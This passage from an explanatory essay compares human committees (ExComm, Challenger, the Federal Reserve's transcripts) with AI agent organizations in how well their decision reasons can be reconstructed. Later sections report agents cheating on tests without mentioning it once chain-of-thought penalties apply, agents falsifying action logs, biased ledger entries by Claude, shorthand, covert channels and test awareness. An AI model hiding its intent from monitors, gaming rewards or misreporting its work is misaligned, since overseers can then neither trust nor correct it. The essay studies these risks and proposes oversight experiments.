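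The way people are questioned can also affect how accurately they recall their choices. In a 2013 experiment, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues swapped photographs in the same way. Participants ordinarily detected about a third of the swaps, but they detected about four-fifths when a trained interviewer had first helped them go back over how they made the choice. A good interviewer might therefore learn more from a committee's members than an ordinary cross-examination would, if the interview takes place soon enough. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts most accurately when they say them aloud during a task, and less accurately when they explain themselves afterward. A model's chain of thought is also produced during the task, but it may not be as accurate as a person's spoken thoughts.

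### Reasons that belong to no member

Even if all seven members of a committee were honest and understood their own motives, they might not be able to say why the committee decided as it did. Suppose three people must choose between A and B, and agree to pick B, the cheaper option, only if its parts are reliable enough and the saving is large enough to matter.

| | B's parts are reliable enough | The saving is large enough | Vote |
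|---|---|---|---|
| Site manager | Yes | Yes | B |
| Accountant | Yes | No | A |
| Engineer | No | Yes | A |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | A |

The committee chooses A over B by two votes to one, although most members think B's parts are reliable enough and most think the saving is large enough. One of the members who vote for A thinks B's parts are too unreliable, and the other thinks the saving is too small, so neither reason has majority support. If the minutes recorded the majority's view on each point, the committee would seem to have found for B and then chosen A.

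The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, generalizing a puzzle the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in courts with several judges. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule can't fully remove it. If a rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives the members equal weight, and settles every question by the same pattern of votes, it will sometimes give the group contradictory opinions.

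Contradictions of this kind needn't be rare. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of opinion on the two points, the dilemma arises in 6 of the 64 possible outcomes for a committee of three, or about 9 percent, and in about 18 percent for a committee of seven. Real members tend to agree more than this assumes, which would usually make the dilemma rarer.

B would have won if the engineer had trusted its parts, or if the accountant had thought more of the saving. Both doubts therefore count as operative reasons under the definition, which is odd because the majority rejected both.

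A group of voting agents would face the same problem, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on who votes. The firm in the supplier example avoids it because one coordinating agent makes the choice, but that agent could reintroduce it by counting its colleagues' recommendations. An outsider with a complete transcript could see each agent's opinion on each point and work out the table, but an outsider with minutes that gave only the vote couldn't tell that there was a puzzle.

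### A committee on tape

A few human groups have left something close to a complete transcript of their meetings. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee publishes its transcripts after about five years. The most closely studied of these groups is ExComm, the advisers President Kennedy called together in October 1962 after American planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy secretly taped their meetings. Welch and Blight write in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the tapes are "notable for their candor" because hardly anyone but Kennedy knew about them.

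The sociologist David Gibson analyzed how the taped discussions unfolded. He told Penn, his university, that earlier scholars had used the tapes mainly to check a history based on participants' memoirs. *Avoiding catastrophe* (Gibson, 2011) examines the first week of the crisis, which ended in Kennedy's decision to blockade Cuba. A main finding is that members stopped one another from discussing certain dangers, such as what might happen if the United States bombed missiles that were ready to fire. Gibson calls this suppression. *Talk at the Brink*, his account of the whole crisis, describes how the group told the same stories repeatedly and sometimes settled on a course only after the most frightening consequences had dropped out of those stories.

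Minutes would almost certainly have left out that someone began to raise a danger and a colleague talked over them, since a secretary who records decisions has no reason to note it. Memoirs would be little better, because people seldom remember their own interruptions. A recording can therefore show which considerations the group failed to take up, as well as those it discussed.

Gibson argues that the decisions depended partly on how conversation works, but only if we believe that the meetings shaped how Kennedy saw his options. The tapes can't establish this, because they record what Kennedy said and not what he was thinking. He may have kept the danger of the missiles firmly in mind after his advisers stopped discussing it. Gibson also gives weight to events in Cuba, in Moscow and at sea. In *Telling, but Perhaps not Believing*, which concerns a later crisis, he warns that hindsight tends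 to give too much credit to the quality of the deliberation or the wisdom of those involved.

The tapes also leave out a crucial meeting. On the evening of October 27, Kennedy met a few advisers in the Oval Office and agreed that his brother Robert would privately assure the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would also be removed. The others on ExComm didn't learn of the assurance. McGeorge Bundy, who was there as national security adviser, described the meeting in a 1988 book. For a quarter of a century, historians who knew only what ExComm had discussed would have been missing an important part of how the crisis ended.

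ExComm's 20-odd hours of talk come to perhaps 180,000 words, which a person could read in about 12 hours, so size was not the difficulty. The tapes are less complete than the agents' transcripts because they include no private reasoning. The closest equivalent in an AI organization would be a log of the messages between agents with the chains of thought removed.

### What questions and documents can do

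A committee's defenders can reply that outsiders recover the reasons for most decisions well enough without complete transcripts. The Rogers Commission had a much worse record of Thiokol's half-hour discussion in Utah before the Challenger launch than anyone would have of an AI organization, but it still produced a detailed account within months by questioning people and comparing their answers with the documents. Mulloy testified that everyone at NASA had known about the O-rings and that the readiness reviews would show it. The Commission checked the reviews for the flight and found no mention of them. Two NASA managers, Judson Lovingood and Stanley Reinartz, heard the same early call with Thiokol, but only Lovingood understood the company to be recommending a delay. A summary by either man would have hidden the disagreement.

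Documents alone can also be enough. British law requires directors to declare any interest in a transaction with their company, and many companies keep a register of such interests. If the chair's sister owned A and the chair never said so, B would have a strong complaint, and the lawyer would not need to find out what the chair had been thinking. Agents don't own shares or have relatives. Their owners and developers do have interests, but a preference for whichever supplier comes first on a list serves no one's interest, so no register or bank statement would reveal it.

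Investigators may also stop looking too soon when they think they know what someone wanted. The Challenger commissioners had a ready explanation in schedule pressure and an important customer, and Vaughan started from the same one before the documents changed her mind. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the managers had looked "amoral" and "calculating" in the official report.

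Witnesses helped correct that mistake. Boisjoly and Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, explained the technology to Vaughan by telephone over several years, and the managers corrected her account of the procedures. People can tell an investigator what their words meant, even when they are unreliable about why they acted. Such explanations matter most for tacit knowledge, which an outsider may not know to ask about until a member points out a misunderstanding.

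### Giving both groups the same decision

The fairest test would give the same decision to human committees and groups of agents, then ask outsiders to reconstruct the reasons. Nobody can replay a human committee, but researchers could recruit many committees and randomly give half a file that lists A first and the other half one that lists B first. If A won much more often when listed first, the order influenced the committees' decisions overall, even though no single committee could show it.

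This would be expensive. Even with 840 people, in 60 seven-person committees for each version of the file, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the researchers would have to plant strong influences. They could also borrow the design that Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, in which each member knows some facts that the others don't and the best option becomes clear only when they pool them. The researchers would then know which fact should have mattered and could check whether anyone mentioned it.

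The researchers would score the outsiders as in the reading test with a fixed number of hours, but would give each outsider only one kind of record. Outsiders studying a committee would get a trained secretary's minutes, the minutes plus interviews with the members, or a full recording. Those studying agents would get the messages alone or the complete transcript, with or without replay. Comparing the recording with the messages would show how people and agents differ when neither record includes private thoughts. Adding interviews for the committees and chains of thought for the agents would show which is the better guide to the missing reasons.

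In a test of how easily people can follow recorded meetings, the choice of participants would matter as much as their number. Strangers in a laboratory share no history or private vocabulary, so they would have to explain themselves to one another, and their recordings would be unusually easy to follow. Purchasing teams that had worked together for ten years would be a much harder and more realistic test.

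## Whether being recorded changes what is said

A purchasing team that knows outsiders will study its recordings may talk more carefully. Kennedy's advisers were candid partly because hardly any of them knew about the tapes. Measuring the effect requires a group that talked for years without expecting its words to be published and then learned that all of them would be, as happened at the US Federal Reserve in 1993.

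### A committee that thought the tapes were gone

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has seven governors and twelve regional bank presidents when full. Staff began taping its meetings in the 1970s to help them write the minutes. According to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), members believed the staff erased the tapes afterward. The staff did record over them, but only after typing and filing nearly verbatim transcripts. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

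Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan warned Congress that members of the Fed's policy committee needed to try out half-formed ideas in private. Otherwise, he feared, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Formal votes are a poor test of his prediction because they already hide a lot of disagreement. Meade (2005) found that members objected in discussion more often than they dissented in the vote, and cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40 percent in private conference and 9 percent in published decisions. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, therefore compared how often members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals in discussion before and after the change, using 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. They found that members became less willing to voice dissent. In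 a working paper on the same data, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported this for opinions on both current rates and the "bias", the committee's leaning on future policy.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of publication from the effects of other changes. A long economic expansion began in 1991, for example, and may have given members less to argue about.

### More preparation, less argument

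Hansen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing members who attended the same meetings. In theory, newcomers should care more than veterans about how a transcript affects their reputation, because outsiders know less about them. If publication affects what members say, newcomers should change more than veterans, regardless of economic conditions.

The study used the transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan, about 5.5 million words, and software that groups words into topics based on which ones tend to occur together. Overall, the meetings became more scripted after 1993, with less back-and-forth and more numbers. When members took turns describing the economy, after weeks of preparation, newcomers cited more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to veterans. When members discussed what to do about interest rates and had to react to Greenspan's proposal, newcomers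 spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

Publication therefore seems to have made newcomers both better prepared and more conformist. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members, especially Greenspan, later discussed the topics a newcomer had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, and they conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. But the measure only tracks what people talked about, so it doesn't establish that the committee made better decisions.

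Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate that directly, using a mathematical model of how members vote and data from 1970 to 2008. They too found less dissent on average after 1993. Yet according to their model, publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, though it helped in recessions and hurt in booms. The main reason was that members suppressed their own leanings toward high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

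Better decisions aren't necessarily easier to explain. A member who favors low rates but votes for a rise to look impartial is unlikely to admit it when the public will read the transcript. The older transcripts may be more useful for learning members' reasons. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) studied meetings from 1966 to 1990 and found that the reasons members gave accounted for far more of their differences over policy than did the staff forecasts they had all received.

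### Moving the argument to another room

The drop in voiced dissent may have happened because members kept their objections to themselves or because they argued somewhere else first. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) offers a theory of the second explanation.

Their model has a committee of three, each of whom is either smart and sees the right answer or dumb and learns nothing useful. Nobody knows who is which. Smart members always agree, so agreement is a sign of competence. The committee starts out skeptical of change and should approve one only if all three members favor it, so an outsider who sees a change can infer that they agreed. If half of all potential members are smart, the outsider should put the chance that each member is smart at 64 percent after a change and 46 percent after no change. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore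 sometimes approve a change that only two of them favor.

Publishing the transcript removes this temptation, because the outsider can see who disagreed. But members still want to hide disagreement, so they meet informally beforehand and then agree with each other on the record. If everyone attends the earlier meeting, publication achieves nothing. If only some do, they decide with less information, and the outcome is typically worse than if the official meeting had stayed closed.

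Swank and colleagues find the Fed's record broadly consistent with this, but the support is indirect because private meetings leave no transcripts. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that when he joined, the chairman would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 is meant to make federal bodies decide in public. The Fed committee isn't bound by the act but says it stays close to its rules, though it keeps its meetings closed. According to Hansen and colleagues, the act forbids a whole committee from meeting in advance, but they can't rule out meetings between two members. A series of these can serve much the same purpose as a full meeting. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents, who work in other cities and have fewer chances to visit the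 chairman. So private talks probably didn't produce the changes they measured, though the governors may still have had some of their arguments in private instead.

Swank and colleagues see the same habit in the Dutch parliament. It debates in public, but parties settle many decisions in private, and politicians who promise openness before an election go back to private bargaining afterward.

Some kinds of openness avoid this problem. According to Swank and colleagues, Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that an employer always gains from seeing how an expert's decisions turn out, but may lose from seeing the decisions themselves, because an expert who is being watched may ignore private information and do what a capable expert would be expected to do. In the supplier case, the committee's employer could track how often A's parts fail without giving members any new reason to perform for the record.

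### Training can change the words and leave the behavior

AI agents have no careers, but training rewards some of their outputs over others, and this can affect their written reasoning much as publishing transcripts affected newcomers at the Fed.

Suppose a coding agent earns one point for passing its tests. It passes 90 percent of the time if it cheats and 40 percent if it doesn't. Its developer notices that it writes about cheating in its chain of thought, and starts deducting a point whenever it does. The agent now averages minus 0.1 points if it cheats and writes about it, 0.4 if it works honestly, and 0.9 if it cheats without writing about it. The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, as the developer wanted, but silent cheating still scores highest. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if the agent occasionally cheats without writing about it, it will learn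 to do so more often.

Davies and Bearman warn, citing a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, that penalizing certain content in the chain of thought pushes a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing what it does. Rewarding good reasoning could have the same effect. If a firm trained its agents on how well their reasons for a purchase read, the agents might cite safety reports more often without buying differently.

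The simplest protection is to hide the chain of thought from the grader. A grader that sees only the result can't reward one account of the reasons over another. This is why it matters that OpenAI is fairly confident it didn't directly reward or punish the contents of Astra's chain of thought. The policy resembles Prat's result in that the developer judges the outcome and avoids judging the deliberation.

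A rule against training agents on a monitor's alarms will be hard to stick to. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running. Developers will be tempted to use a monitor that good as a training signal, but doing so would teach the agents which words set it off.

### Watching one's own words

A Fed member who learned about the transcripts in October could speak differently in November. Whether an agent could do the same depends on how well it can control its reasoning text when it has a reason to. Davies and Bearman cite work by Yueh-Han and colleagues suggesting that reasoning models struggle to do this. That was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning text will have trouble disguising its reasoning.

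The results for newer models are less reassuring. Astra controls the form of its reasoning far better than its predecessor did, and Anthropic reported that, with the prompt that worked best, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than Claude Mythos Preview. Davies and Bearman think a model probably needs this kind of control before it can actively mislead a reader, but they point out that having it doesn't make the model's reasoning false. The model would also have to choose to use it, and to disguise its reasoning without doing worse on the task.

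The Hugging Face agents give some idea of when agents would use it. Those that falsified their action logs did not alter their chains of thought. Like the Fed committee, they were careful about the record they thought someone would read.

### A ledger that agents write themselves

Agents that work together often keep a shared record, such as a ledger of incidents or notes on a customer. Unlike a log that software keeps automatically, this record contains what each agent thinks is worth adding. *RelLedger* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's history with a person affects what the agent records.

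In one case, the agent learns that Casey Taylor may have submitted a sampling log a day late. An independent check puts the probability at 35 percent, and a slow submission service might explain the delay. The agent can place a fixed notice about this in a third person's record or do nothing. In one version, the agent and Casey have had a heated private argument and now avoid each other, while in others they are friends or strangers. The prompt describes the relationship as unrelated to the event, and the versions are otherwise identical.

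Claude Sonnet 5 sent the notice about 62 percentage points more often when it had quarreled with the person than when they were friends, with a 95 percent interval of 54 to 70 points. The gaps for the other four models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, ranged from about −3 to +5 points. The size of Claude's bias depends on the wording. In a related test, the effect of a quarrel ranged from 9 to 51 points as Huang and colleagues rewrote the histories. When the message also advised the recipient not to work with the person, Claude's gap nearly disappeared.

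Huang and colleagues also simulated a company in which agents read customer records and decided whether to enter an event in the company's ledger. The customers' histories contained the same facts in either a friendly or an irritated tone. Bad relations had the opposite effect.

| Events that Claude put on the record | Good relations | Bad relations |
|---|---|---|
| Notices about a person | 15% | 82% |
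| Entries in the company's ledger (majority of three runs) | 87.5% | 37.5% |

One possible explanation is that a notice counts against the person it concerns, while some ledger entries protect the customer. In one case, someone had dismissed a suspicious login without entering it for review. In both settings, Claude may have favored people it got on with, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

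Someone who read only the notices would think that the people Claude had quarreled with caused more than five times as much trouble as its friends, although the events were equally likely in both groups. Other agents that relied on the record made the same kind of mistake. Across five models acting as recipients, the share that checked on an event was 53 to 67 percentage points higher after a quarrel than after a friendship. When Huang and colleagues forced every notice into the record, the largest gap fell to 13 points.

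A complete transcript would let an investigator catch this, because it would contain the history the agent had read, the event, and the choice to send nothing. A ledger with no entry looks the same whether nothing happened or an agent left something out. But the firm's other agents work from the ledger, not from each other's transcripts. One of them could accurately write that it had skipped a review because the ledger was empty, and the investigator would have to trace the omission back to another agent. Huang and colleagues told the models to answer without explanation, so their study can't show whether Claude would have mentioned the quarrel in its reasoning.

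A firm can reduce the problem by leaving its agents less discretion. When the prompt gave the costs of a needless notice and a missed event, the histories made very little difference. If a needless notice costs 3 and a missed event costs 7, the agent should send a notice whenever the probability is above 3 / (3 + 7), or 30 percent. It should therefore report a 35 percent risk whether it concerns a friend or an enemy. However, few rules about what belongs in a ledger or a committee's minutes are as exact as this one.

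### Shorthand

Agents can also make their messages harder for outsiders to follow without trying to hide anything, as the Hugging Face agents did with their shorthand. Davies and Bearman report two other signs of this. Schoen and colleagues observed frontier reasoning models departing from standard English and using words in ways that readers find unnatural. In a recent report on other misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside passages of their reasoning, presumably because readers wouldn't have understood the originals.

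These observations show that shorthand occurs, but not that it grows steadily as agents work together. The passages from OpenAI and from Schoen and colleagues are also chains of thought, not messages between agents. Google, by contrast, calls the reasoning of its newest model legible. People develop private vocabularies too, as Vaughan found with NASA's use of "waive", but she could ask the engineers what they had meant. An investigator could ask another copy of the model to translate the shorthand, but the translation might be fluent and wrong.

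Researchers could, however, check such a translation with the paraphrasing test for hidden messages. They would replace the agents' messages with plain-English versions partway through a job and see whether the recipients made the same choices.

### Do agents have a corridor?

Committee members can always talk privately over lunch, and no law can ensure that all such conversations are recorded. AI agents in a firm seem able to communicate only through the systems the firm gives them, so if it logs all of those, they cannot meet privately. That would be a large advantage for AI organizations, but it depends on several conditions.

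The log has to cover every route by which one agent can affect another, including routes nobody built for that purpose. The July agents talked through a system for installing software, and agents could use any file or outside service they can both write to in the same way. The agents must not be able to change the log. Its text also has to show what the agents are thinking and telling each other. Reasoning that never becomes text is as private as a committee member's unspoken thoughts, and two agents could in principle hide a message in their choice of words.

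The people who run the firm can still talk in private. Two managers could agree over lunch to favor A and tell the agents to "give weight to established relationships". The log would record the instruction and the agents' honest efforts to follow it, but not the agreement.

Even so, the firm can do more than the committee to prevent unrecorded communication. It can block unapproved channels and check that every message an agent received also appears in its sender's transcript. A committee would have to ask its members to stop talking privately outside meetings.

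### Telling half the agents that someone will read

The Fed's change of policy can't be repeated, but researchers could run a similar test on agents. They would give many copies of a firm the same supplier file. The file would include a planted consideration, such as the order of the list, whose effect the researchers had already measured by replay. They would tell half the copies that outside auditors would read every word, and the other half that nobody would. They would compare how often each half chose supplier A and how often its transcripts mentioned the order. If mentions fell from 60 percent to 40 percent, about 100 runs in each half would usually be enough to detect it.

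A second experiment would test the effect of training. Researchers would penalize one set of agents for mentioning list order in their reasoning, leave another set alone, and check whether the first set stopped favoring the first name or only stopped mentioning the order. In a third experiment, they would give agents a channel, tell them nobody logged it, and secretly record it to see how many agents used it and for what.

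Researchers could run the first and third experiments with human committees. Volunteers would agree beforehand that they might be recorded at unannounced times. The researchers would tell half the committees that the transcript of their meeting would be published, and would give every committee a coffee break before the meeting. Unlike in the Fed studies, they could observe what members said during the break and compare it with the official discussion.

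The agents might realize they are being tested, as models sometimes do. Researchers would need to search the transcripts for signs of suspicion and report the results with and without the runs that show it. If agents that were told about auditors mentioned list order less often but favored A just as much, a firm would learn more by not announcing its audits. Unannounced audits might not work for long, because later models could be trained on descriptions of them.
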